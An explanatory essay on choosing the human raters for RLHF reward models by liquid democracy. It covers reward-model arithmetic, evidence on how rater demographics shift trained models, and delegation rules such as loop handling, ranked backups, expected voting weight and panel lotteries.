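# Choosing the human raters for reward models by liquid democracy

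## Who rates AI outputs, and the proposal to let people delegate the task

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Companies apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, after a first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. A model with only that first stage of training tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful material, and RLHF steers it towards responses that people prefer. The people who judge the outputs are raters, whom research papers also call "annotators" or "labellers".

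Companies mostly hire raters through contractors, and the people who use an AI system or are affected by it have no say in who is chosen. One proposal borrows from liquid democracy, in which each person either votes or passes their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. Everyone affected by an AI system would have the right to judge its outputs and could pass that right on in the same way. Those who didn't pass it on would be the raters.

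### From a rater's choice to a trained model

RLHF starts with a prompt, x, and two responses to it, y₀ and y₁. A rater reads both and picks the better one, often with little instruction about what "better" means. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a neural network r that gives any response a numerical score. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the usual assumption behind the fit, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers y₁ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

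P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the response that a rater chose and y⁻ the one passed over, the choice adds this amount to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

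−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

In the last step, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original version. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and apply much the same loss directly to the language model.

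This loss does not depend on who the rater was, so the mix of raters directly affects the scores. Buyl and colleagues use the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One response tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while another says that the user is surely healthy and needs sleep. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of raters with medical training and 30% of other raters prefer the warning. If four raters in five have medical training, the warning wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of comparisons. The loss is smallest when the predicted chance equals that share, so the warning's reward is higher by ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If only one rater in five has medical training, the warning wins 40% of comparisons and the gap becomes ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, so the reward model favours the reassuring response even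 though no rater's preference has changed.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify the gap. Training commonly includes a penalty, of strength β, based on how far the model's probabilities have moved. With this penalty, ideal training would multiply the odds of one response over the other by e^(gap/β). At β = 0.1, the first pool's ratings would multiply the odds of the warning by about 4,800, and the second pool's would divide them by about 58. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it can still turn a 70–30 split among raters into nearly fixed behavior in the chatbot.

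For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a platform for hiring study participants. Each participant scored five responses to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Raters disagreed about the same response in 85% of cases. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

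The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. Pooled over the seven models, training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 percentage points, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 4.6 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

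These effects are real but modest, and they come from an extreme comparison between raters all from one group and raters all from another. A realistic change in the mix of raters should change a model less. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot about toxicity, with agreement ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How disagreement was handled mattered more than the raters' sex. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on only the majority's verdict cut it by 15.8. The effect of raters on a model therefore depends on how their judgements are combined as well as on who they are. Liquid democracy affects both, since it selects the raters and gives them unequal weights.

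### How companies find raters now

Most raters get their work through an intermediary. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, distinguishes outsourcing firms, which employ data workers, from online crowdwork platforms, where workers pick up tasks. In the United States, AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. They describe a workforce behind "complex webs of contractors".

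Part of the market has moved towards professionals. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Some of its contractors work on ChatGPT. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors read real users' conversations and rate the responses, and that a single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand people. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who take such jobs include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees and few job offers.

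*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows one rater under the pseudonym Katya. She had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. A LinkedIn post led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer asked about her CV; a contract, a background check and monitoring software followed. Managers referred to the company whose AI she was training only as "the client". In a later job she scored a chatbot's conversations with real users, including whether the tone was right. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, and they had no part in choosing her as a rater. This is a news site's account of one person, but it shows how distant raters can be from the users whose conversations they score.

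Users do some of the rating themselves. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that the answers go into later reward models. These raters are among the people the models affect, but they include only the users who happened to answer.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, call the usual rater pools convenience samples, which over-represent some demographic groups and under-represent others. The term fits the newer professional pools less well, because companies such as Mercor select raters for expertise. In both cases, the raters have no tie to the people on whose behalf they judge. One contractor told Cox about choosing responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose. An employer might catch that, but the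 users had no way to detect it or to send someone else in the rater's place.

### The proposal, and what has become of it

In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos define liquid democracy as a family of mechanisms centred on delegation. Each participant votes directly or names a proxy, who may cast all the votes collected so far or pass them on. In fuller versions, people can also delegate by topic and take a delegation back at any time. An early version came in 1884, when Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) suggested that election candidates might transfer votes they had received. Gordon Tullock proposed in 1967 that citizens choose between voting and delegating, and Bryan Ford formalised onward delegation in 2002.

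If Amina names Boris, Boris names Chen, and Chen votes, Chen is the final delegate and has a weight of three, which counts Amina's vote, Boris's vote and Chen's own. Delegation chains can split or form a loop, and a working system needs rules for both cases.

The suggestion to choose raters by liquid democracy appears in one sentence of a position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The paper starts from a "stakeholder population", everyone whom an AI system will affect, and mentions several ways to form a smaller group when a developer cannot ask them all. The developer can draw a sample, using either statistical methods for stratified sampling or research on selecting citizens' assemblies by lottery (sortition). The stakeholders can elect representatives under a proportional voting rule, or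 they might "delegate their feedback rights to others (who may in turn delegate, etc.)".

The phrase "feedback rights" implies a right that nobody has at present; rating is a job assigned by a company or its contractor. Before anyone can delegate, somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are and give each of them an equal claim to judge. Conitzer and colleagues don't settle how to do this, or how to set weights, panel size and pay. They say that the choice of raters, which earlier projects had left to marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, deserves a more in-depth discussion.

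That discussion has not covered delegation. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have developed the one-sentence proposal into a full mechanism or tried it with human raters. Grossi and colleagues catalogue 38 papers on liquid democracy, but the machine learning uses they cite concern delegation among models, for instance to prune a group of classifiers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) does involve language models, but its voters are groups of responses sampled from a model, which delegate to one another according to how similar they are. The closest working system that involves people is *Tournesol* (2022), a platform that recommends content by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to contributors' comparisons. It assigns voting rights partly by spreading trust through a network.

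*Liquid Democracy* (Hall, 2025), a short lecture by a political scientist, lists AI oversight among the applications of liquid democracy. Its examples are experiments by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which randomly sampled assemblies advise on what a chatbot should say. These are cases of sortition, because participants are chosen by lottery and do not choose delegates. Sortition has also got further than liquid democracy as a way of choosing raters, since Sana and colleagues have tested it on an existing set of ratings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that large AI companies have explored schemes for democratic control of AI training without meaningfully adopting them.

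Any judgement about delegation among raters has to rely on evidence from other settings, mainly voting theory, laboratory experiments and organisations that already let members delegate.

### What "representative" can mean

Supporters of sortition and supporters of delegation both say they want representative raters, but they can mean different things by "representative". It can mean resemblance, where the panel's traits and views match the population's in proportion. Quotas for age, sex or education aim for this. It can mean authorisation, where people choose who represents them. It can also mean outcome agreement, where the panel's judgements match those the whole population would give. Conitzer and colleagues use this last sense when they ask for a group whose feedback would train the AI to roughly the same result as everybody's feedback.

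A panel can resemble a population, have its authorisation, or predict its choices without doing the other two. In a town of 10,000 people, a hundred residents picked by lottery to fit quotas would resemble the town, but no one would have authorised them. If 6,000 residents delegated their right to rate AI outputs to a well-liked doctor, the doctor would have their authorisation but might resemble very few of them. An outsider who knows the town well might predict what most residents would pick in every comparison, without resembling them or having their authorisation.

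In RLHF, outcome agreement requires matching the proportion of raters on each side as well as predicting the majority correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss fits these proportions, so if raters split 60–40 between two outputs, the gap in reward should be 0.41. Training on a single judge who always sides with the majority would increase the gap without limit unless another part of the training restrained it.

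Delegation automatically provides authorisation, at least from the people who take part. Whether it also produces resemblance or outcome agreement is an empirical question, and people may not always want outcome agreement. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) recalls an old distinction in political theory between a delegate, who acts as the constituents would, and a trustee, who follows their own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the electors of Bristol in 1774. A final delegate in liquid democracy may play either role. Someone who passes their right to rate to a nurse because she knows medicine presumably expects her to disagree with them sometimes. Scoring her on how often she matched the choices they would have made without her training would penalise her for using the medical knowledge they chose her for.

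### What raters are for

Whether authorisation is worth having depends on the role the rater's judgement is meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles, which research papers tend to conflate.

In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, whose makers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. They screened prospective raters for agreement with their judgements, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Delegation has no use here because the designers want raters who think as they do and are best placed to recognise them.

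In the second role, raters provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether an expression is offensive. For facts, delegation helps if people can identify their well-informed acquaintances better than a test or professional qualification could. That is possible, but accuracy would then be the only reason to delegate, and a developer could drop delegation as soon as an exam did better. For community views, the natural tool is a poll. Coyne allows that some people might be unusually good at detecting what their community believes, and peers might be able to identify them. But a random sample measures those beliefs directly, and each layer of delegation replaces the opinion the developer wanted to measure with someone else's reading of it.

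In the third role, authority, a rater's judgement gives the developer a reason to act because of who the rater is, regardless of whether the judgement reflects some truth. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has this authority, and says that for a group to have it, its members must be a random or representative selection of the population and the developer must agree to be bound by their judgement. The group then works as a sort of "mini-legislature". This role suits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard settles. Coyne also recommends it for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

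Coyne observes that a pool of raters today can claim authority only because it is random and representative, since its members were "not voted for in an election" and nobody but the designers consented to them. The main reason to allow delegation here is that it would supply some of the missing consent, but only from people who take part. A person who named Chen as their delegate has a reason to accept Chen's verdict that a person outside the network lacks, and most users of an AI system with a billion users will always be outside it. For those people, it still matters whether the raters are random and representative, and a panel of popular final delegates may not be. Advocates of sortition can fairly say that a lottery treats participants and bystanders alike.

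Coyne's second condition, the developer's agreement, limits what the developer may do afterwards. Removing raters who disagree with the staff, or with each other, makes sense when the raters' role is to extend the designers' views. Doing the same to raters whom the public chose destroys the independence that their authority depends on. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters' independent standing while keeping control of their answers, so that blame for harm seems to pass to people who never had the power. A company would be doing this if it invited the public to delegate and then quietly removed final delegates whose answers didn't match its own.

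## From statements of trust to weights

People can hold a developer to their choice of raters only if their statements of trust are turned into weights by a fixed rule that anyone can rerun. The basic rule is simple. It takes one statement from each person, builds a graph from the statements, follows each chain of delegations to its end, and weights each final delegate by the number of chains that end there. Most of the research concerns chains that never reach a final delegate, and people who delegate but then decide to judge something themselves.

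### The basic count

Each person either agrees to judge or names someone else. For example, in a group of ten people, A to J, E and J agree to judge. A, B and C name D, while D, F and G name E. H and I name each other.

These statements form a directed graph, the trust network, with a point for each person and an arrow from each person to whomever they named. Nobody has more than one outgoing arrow, though any number can come in. To find A's final delegate, the software follows A's arrow to D and D's arrow to E, and stops there because E judges. It also has to stop if it reaches someone who neither judges nor delegates, or someone it has already passed, since it would otherwise go round forever. In those two cases the chain has no final delegate and the vote counts for nothing. The weight of a final delegate i is

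w(i) = 1 + the number of other people whose chains end at i

| Person | Names | Chain | Final delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D | to D, then E | E |
| D, F, G | E | to E | E |
| E | nobody | none | E |
| H | I | to I, then back to H | nobody |
| I | H | to H, then back to I | nobody |
| J | nobody | none | J |

E has a weight of 7, J has 1, and two votes disappear. D and E each received three delegations directly, but D passes all its votes on, so it has no weight.

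People would soon tire of filling in a new form for every decision. In *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, Grossi and Nitsche (2025) describe how LiquidFeedback, a liquid democracy platform for organisations, avoids this. A member sets a default delegate once and can then name someone different for a policy area or a single issue. The most specific delegation takes priority. In a rating scheme, D might name E by default and a nurse for medical prompts. The software would then build a separate graph for each topic and run the same count on each.

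### Loops and absent delegates

H and I lose their votes because they trust each other, which is not a good reason to take away their say. An absent delegate can do more damage. If E stops judging, the seven votes E holds are lost, and J, whom nobody named, becomes the only rater.

LiquidFeedback's developers think both problems come from treating delegation and participation as alternatives. Their software suspends a delegation whenever the person who made it acts. If H judges a comparison, the software ignores H's delegation to I for that comparison, I's vote goes to H, and H has a weight of 2. A loop therefore loses votes only when every member is inactive, as Behrens (2015) points out in *Circular Delegations*. Likewise, D can judge a comparison when E is away, and would carry four votes.

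Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2022), in *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, add that some active participants create loops on purpose, as an extra fallback. They also oppose software that automatically saves votes that would otherwise go unused. They argue that people who see their delegate doing nothing can name someone else, and that the network might lose its ability to learn if the software hides such failures. They offer no data for this argument, which assumes that people watch their delegates. A party member may notice that a delegate missed the vote on the manifesto, but someone who delegates to a rater probably won't notice that the rater skipped 40 comparisons out of 5,000.

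Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026), in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, asked whether people who act in their own interest would form loops. In their model, each person has a position on a line of opinion, a fixed chance of voting in any given election, and a tolerance, the greatest distance at which they would accept a representative. A person gains their tolerance minus the distance to whoever ends up voting on their behalf, and gains nothing if nobody does. Each person chooses a default delegate to maximise their average gain. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain more by changing only their own choice.

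The main theorem assumes that acceptance is mutual and that nobody is certain to vote or certain to abstain. In every equilibrium, each connected group of two or more people then contains exactly one loop. To see why there must be a loop, suppose that a group's chains all end at Rosa, who has named nobody. Sam delegates directly to Rosa, so he finds her acceptable, and because acceptance is mutual, she finds him acceptable too. Naming Sam can't hurt Rosa, since the delegation applies only when she doesn't vote, and it helps her whenever he votes and she doesn't. So she has a reason to name him, and the chains then end in a loop. If raters H and I each judge half the time, independently, their loop raises the chance that someone judges for H from 50% to 75%.

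In random simulations, where acceptance was not always mutual, nearly every connected group still contained a loop, averaging about five people. The simulated equilibria reached at least about 98% of an upper bound on total gain, while voting without delegation reached about half. But equilibria don't always exist, and Brill and colleagues give a counterexample with only three voters.

The theorem's assumptions fit raters poorly. A full-time rater is almost certain to judge, and most members of the public are almost certain not to. Acceptance is often one-way, because a patient may name a nurse who has no reason to name the patient in return. Brill and colleagues show that loops need not form when either assumption fails. Loops can still form by accident, and if H and I never judge anything, their votes are lost every time. A rating scheme therefore needs another way to repair loops besides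 suspension.

### Ranked backups

One fix is to let people name several delegates in order of preference. If H lists I first and J as a backup, the software skips I, because that delegation leads back to H, and uses J instead. I's vote passes through H to J, so J's weight rises to 3 and no vote is lost. *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2023) reports that in earlier simulations, one or two backups per person left almost nobody without a final delegate.

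Backups can also give a vote more than one route. Suppose that I lists E as a backup too. H's vote can go directly to J, H's second choice, or through I, H's first choice, to E, I's second choice. Similarly, I's vote can go directly to E or through H to J. In *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021) write each route as a sequence of ranks to compare rules for choosing between routes. For H, the direct route is (2) and the route through I is (1, 2).

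Depth-first delegation compares routes by their first ranks, then by their second ranks if the first are equal, and so on, so it picks (1, 2) for both people. Breadth-first delegation picks the shortest route, and MinSum picks the route with the smallest sum of ranks. Both send H's vote directly to J and I's directly to E. BordaBranching picks a set of arrows for everyone together, one per delegating person, with the smallest total rank. Here, either H or I gets their first choice, depending on a tie-break.

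| Rule | H's vote | I's vote | Weight of E | Weight of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | E | J | 8 | 2 |
| Breadth-first or MinSum | J | E | 8 | 2 |
| BordaBranching, if H follows I | E | E | 9 | 1 |
| BordaBranching, if I follows H | J | J | 7 | 3 |
| Random walk | half E, half J | half E, half J | 8 | 2 |

Depth-first delegation sends H's vote through I to E, but sends I's own vote through H to J. A rule is confluent if votes that reach the same person follow the same path from there, which lets people in the middle of a chain see where the votes they pass on will go. Breadth-first delegation and MinSum are confluent, but they let raters gain weight by copying. Suppose H offers to judge instead of delegating to J, and secretly copies J's answers. I's first choice now judges, so I's vote moves from E to H. The combined weight of H and J rises from 2 to 3, although the panel has gained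 no new opinion. Two raters could arrange this by private message, and a developer would find it hard to tell copying from agreement.

A rule is copy-robust if such a switch leaves the combined weight unchanged. Brill and colleagues prove that no rule that only compares sequences of ranks is both confluent and copy-robust. BordaBranching has both properties because it uses the whole graph, but its tie-break has to favour some people over others in identical positions, for instance by alphabetical order. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin later proved that no rule can be confluent, be copy-robust and ignore people's identities without splitting votes.

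Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin solve this by splitting votes, using a random walk that starts at each delegating person. Each step follows an arrow of rank r with probability proportional to ε^r, and the rule uses the limit as ε shrinks to zero. Backups then matter only where the first choices form a loop. A walk from H goes back and forth between H and I many times before it leaves, and it is equally likely to leave from either, so half of H's vote goes to E and half to J. The rule satisfies fractional versions of all three conditions, and its results equal the average over all the arrangements that BordaBranching ranks as equally good. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the worst-case bound grows faster than the seventh power of the number of people. That may be acceptable for a club, but it gives little assurance that the algorithm would be fast enough for an AI system's whole user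 base.

A developer with millions of participants might accept a less perfect rule. Brill and colleagues simulated delegations on a Facebook friendship network of 63,731 people because no data on real ranked delegations existed. Under depth-first delegation, the longest chain averaged 35 steps. Breadth-first delegation cut that to fewer than six, but the lowest-ranked delegate it used was, on average, someone's 42nd choice. MinSum did reasonably well on both measures, with a longest chain of about eight steps and a seventh choice at worst.

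LiquidFeedback's developers prefer delegation without ranked backups. In *Preferential Delegation and the Problem of Negative Voting Weight*, Behrens and Swierczek (2015) list seven properties they expect of any delegation system and prove that no system with ranked backups has them all. One is that copying a delegate's vote has the same effect as delegating to them. Another rules out negative voting weight, where a person who had been abstaining delegates to a supporter of the winning proposal and makes it lose. Behrens concludes that equal treatment of direct and delegating voters matters too much to give up. That argument is stronger on a platform where people often suspend their delegations than in a rating scheme where most people never would.

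People could also fall back on their own judgement. In *Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations* (Colley, Grandi and Novaro, 2021), each person ranks their delegations and ends the list with their own vote, which may be an abstention. If H and I did this, one of the paper's procedures would use both of their votes, each with a weight of 1. Another would pick one of them at random, say H, and keep I's delegation to H, so H would judge with a weight of 2 and I wouldn't need to judge. People can't vote in advance on two chatbot responses that don't exist yet, so a rating scheme would have to invite them to judge when the chain of delegations fails.

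### What "trust-weighted" can mean

The basic count passes whole votes along, but "trust-weighted" can also describe systems that divide votes or shrink them. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (Bersetche, 2022) lets people split a vote among several delegates and keep part of it, with a penalty for long chains. If we ignore the penalty and D gives half to E and half to J, the four votes that D carries divide evenly, so E has 5 and J has 3. Splitting lets D hedge, but A's vote is now divided between two representatives, and A has no single person to hold responsible.

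In viscous democracy, which Boldi and colleagues proposed in 2011, influence fades along the chain. Each step multiplies a vote by a constant α between 0 and 1, and *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) defines a final delegate's weight as the sum of what arrives. At α = 0.5, D, F and G contribute half a vote each to E, while A, B and C contribute a quarter each:

w(E) = 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.25

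At α = 1 this is ordinary liquid democracy. *Liquid FM* (2015), which applied the idea to music recommendations, explains that as α approaches 0, delegations stop counting and everyone has equal power. Delegated votes fade because A trusts D and D trusts E, but A may never have heard of E. The drawback is that A's vote now counts for a quarter of J's only because J agreed to judge, which is hard to defend if everyone affected by an AI system has an equal claim to judge it.

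A trust score that spreads outwards from verified accounts is different again, since its main purpose is to limit the influence of false ones.

### Expected voting weight

Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, arrive at similar arithmetic without shrinking anyone's vote. They start from delegations that people can suspend, and assume that on any decision each person delegates with probability p and votes directly otherwise. A's vote reaches D if A delegates, which has probability p. It reaches E only if A and D both delegate, which has probability p². A person's expected voting weight is the number of votes that they can expect to receive, including their own. With one delegate per person, it is

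EVW(i) = 1 + Σ p^d(j, i)

where the sum runs over everyone j whose chain leads to i, and d(j, i) is the number of steps. At p = 0.5 and without backups, E scores 3.25 and D scores 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. H and I score 1.5 each, and the other six people score 1.

The scores add up to 14.75, although there are only ten votes, because some votes count towards more than one score. A's vote, for example, counts towards both D's score and E's, since it passes through D whenever D delegates. To find how many votes each person casts, suppose that E and J always judge and the others do so half the time. On average, E casts 3.25 votes, J casts 1 and D casts 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. H and I together cast 1.5, and A, B, C, F and G together cast 2.5. That makes 9.5. The missing half vote is the average loss from the one time in four when neither H nor I judges, whereas the basic count loses two votes every time.

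Critics of liquid democracy worry that onward delegation lets one person collect votes without limit. A chain of ℓ people does add ℓ to the basic weight of the person at its end. To the expected weight it adds only

p + p² + … + p^ℓ = p(1 − p^ℓ)/(1 − p)

which never exceeds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, even an endless chain adds at most one vote. Grossi and Nitsche give the example of 10,000 delegations to one person. In a single chain they bring that person's expected total to about 2 votes, whereas if they all come directly the total is 5,001.

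Grossi and Nitsche therefore argue that a ban on onward delegation could backfire. If A, B and C could no longer rely on D to pass their votes on, they might name E themselves. E's basic weight would stay at 7, but E's expected weight would rise from 3.25 to 4, because D could no longer intercept their votes. The outcome depends on how people would react. A, for example, might stop taking part.

The limit applies to a single chain, but trust networks can branch. Suppose that everyone except the people at the far ends receives three delegations. There are then 3^d people at distance d from the top, and each of their votes arrives with probability 0.5^d, so each layer adds more than the one before. With ten layers, 88,572 people delegate to the person at the top, directly or through others, and that person's expected weight is about 171. If they all delegated directly, the expected weight would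 be 44,287. The weight still grows without limit as layers are added. Suspension slows the build-up of power through onward delegation by an amount that depends on the network's shape.

Expected voting weight is related to PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages. Both can be described by a walker who starts at a random point and, at each step, follows an arrow with probability p or otherwise stops. PageRank reflects how often the walker visits a point, while expected voting weight reflects the chance that the walker visits it at all. The two measures agree when there are no loops. In the loop between H and I, PageRank counts H's own vote again each time it returns to H, so at p = 0.5 and on the same scale, H scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Every member of a loop scores 2, however long the loop is. Expected voting weight gives H 1.5, and would give it 1.75 in a loop of three.

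PageRank therefore lets H gain power by delegating. If H dropped the delegation to I, H's PageRank would fall from 2 to 1.5, even though the same people would still support H. H's expected voting weight is 1.5 either way. Grossi and colleagues require that a person's power not depend on whom that person names. They prove that, when each person names at most one delegate, only expected voting weight satisfies this requirement together with four others, one of which is that people in unconnected parts of the network don't affect each other's power.

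### When a rater would suspend a delegation

All of this depends on p, which Grossi and colleagues set to the same value for everyone. Members of a platform with a few dozen votes a year might vote directly on half of them, but reward models need thousands of comparisons. If a developer wants 50,000 and an ordinary participant is willing to judge 50, p is 0.999.

| Chance of delegating, p | Expected weight of E | Expected weight of D | Most that a single chain can add |
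|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.13 | 3.70 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 6.91 | 3.97 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 6.99 | 4.00 | 999 |

At p = 0.999, E's expected weight is almost the full 7, and suspension hardly limits anyone's power. A shared value of p also hides the difference between paid raters and everyone else. A full-time rater almost never delegates, so they keep nearly every vote that reaches them. Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that the chance of voting varies with people's time and interest, and with how much is at stake.

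Timing is another obstacle. A vote stays open for a set period, after which the software can identify who hasn't voted. A developer usually sends a comparison to only one rater or a few, so most people never get the chance to suspend their delegation. To give them that chance, the developer would have to show every comparison to every participant and wait for their responses.

Suspension is more realistic for a short list of contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should express views on abortion, which a developer could open to everyone for two weeks. Suspension could also work by topic. If D, a keen cook, judged all the cooking prompts and delegated the rest, D would have a weight of 4 on cooking and E a weight of 3, while E would keep the full weight of 7 on everything else. Each rater would then need a separate weight for each topic.

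## From weights to a panel and a training loss

A final delegate's weight has no effect on an AI system until that person rates something. Liquid democracy doesn't limit the number of final delegates or ensure that they have time to rate, but a rating project has a limited budget. If a developer wants 50,000 comparisons and can afford to train and supervise 145 raters, each rater has to judge about 345 pairs of responses. A trust network could easily produce 3,000 final delegates, or only 20 who would accept that much work.

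In *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy*, Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues (2025) study how an organiser could choose voters on a budget. In their model, each person lists the delegates they would accept and has one cost for voting and another for delegating. Anyone the organiser doesn't pick must have a chain of trust leading to someone picked. Reluctant people may still have to vote if many others trust them, or if voting costs them less than it costs others. A simple procedure finds the cheapest panel. It first picks everyone who would rather vote than delegate. It then finds each group whose members are all linked to one another by chains of trust and trust nobody outside it, and picks one person from any such group not yet represented.

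The smallest panel that can represent everyone therefore has as many members as there are closed groups. The ten-person network needs a panel of three because it has three closed groups: E alone, J alone, and the pair H and I. A network of a million people might have thousands, more than most projects could hire raters for. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues show that if the organiser may leave a given number of people unrepresented, the problem becomes NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

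A developer with a fixed number of seats therefore needs one rule for filling them and another for the leftover votes. To compare possible rules, suppose that 100 participants have produced five final delegates, P, Q, R, S and T, with weights of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, and that the developer can afford two raters.

### Seating the heaviest, or drawing lots

Seating the candidates with the most votes penalises communities that spread their trust over several people. Here it would seat P and Q, who have 65 votes between them. The other 35 votes would seat no one, although they outnumber the 25 that won Q a seat.

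In 2011, Boldi and colleagues proposed a version of this rule for liquid democracy that ranks people by PageRank. *Proportional Selection in Networks* (Papasotiropoulos, Skibski and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fail badly when people may name several delegates. In one example, 40% of voters support one set of candidates, and two other groups, each with 30% of voters, support their own sets. Every candidate in the first set has more support than any candidate outside it, so the first set wins all the seats, however many there are.

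The developer can recover the lost votes by treating R, S and T as absent and asking them to delegate to someone on the panel. If R names Q, Q's weight rises to 45 and exceeds P's. Ranked backup delegates would also recover the votes, without the developer having to ask again.

A lottery in proportion to weight gives everyone's delegate some chance of a seat. *Deterministic Bounds in Committee Selection* (Melnikov, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one, called Stitch, for choosing the committees that run blockchains. Stitch lays the weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that P occupies 0 to 0.40, Q occupies 0.40 to 0.65, and so on. For a panel of M people, it picks a random starting point and marks M points spaced 1/M apart, wrapping around at the end of the line. Anyone whose stretch contains a mark gets a seat, and all seats count equally.

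With two seats, the chances are 80% for P, 50% for Q, 40% for R, 20% for S and 10% for T. With M seats, a person with a share w of the votes has a chance Mw of getting a seat, and each seat carries 1/M of the power, so their expected power is Mw × 1/M = w. Melnikov and colleagues call a lottery fair if it has this property.

A fair lottery can still produce an unrepresentative panel. If the five stretches stay in order, on average one in every ten draws seats Q and T, who have 30 votes between them. T would then have half the say with a twentieth of the votes. Rating is spread over weeks or months, so a developer could reduce the effect of luck by drawing a new panel for each batch of comparisons.

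The calculation works only if nobody's share of the votes exceeds 1/M. With three seats the limit is a third, and P has 40%, so P's stretch would sometimes contain two marks. The developer would then have to give P a double say or accept that P is underrepresented. For a panel of 145, the limit is 0.69%.

It would also be a mistake to draw raters by weight and then weight their ratings. P is eight times as likely as T to get a seat, so if P's ratings also counted eight times as much, P's average contribution would be 64 times T's.

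### A proportional slate

Grossi and colleagues, who proposed expected voting weight, also propose an algorithm for choosing a slate of k people that reflects the structure of a delegation network. They call it MaxMinAbsorb. It starts from the idea that a person with a seat no longer needs a delegate, so votes that reach them stop there. For a possible slate S, let s(i, S) be the number of people whose chains reach i before they reach anyone else on the slate, counting i. The algorithm chooses the slate that makes the smallest of these numbers as large as possible:

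maximise, over all S with k members, the minimum of s(i, S) for i in S

Suppose twelve people form a single chain and there are three seats. The last three people in the chain have the most votes passing through them, so a rule that ranks people by total support seats all three. The tenth person then absorbs ten votes, while the eleventh and twelfth represent only themselves. MaxMinAbsorb instead seats the fourth, eighth and twelfth people, with four votes each.

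To find the slate, the algorithm sets a target, p, and checks whether k people can each have at least p votes. If the network is shaped like a tree, it uses a known method for cutting trees into parts. If there is a loop, it tries seating each of the loop's members in turn, which breaks the loop and leaves a tree. It then works out how many seats each separate part of the network can fill and combines the results. The highest p that works gives the slate. The algorithm runs in polynomial time as long as each person names at most one delegate.

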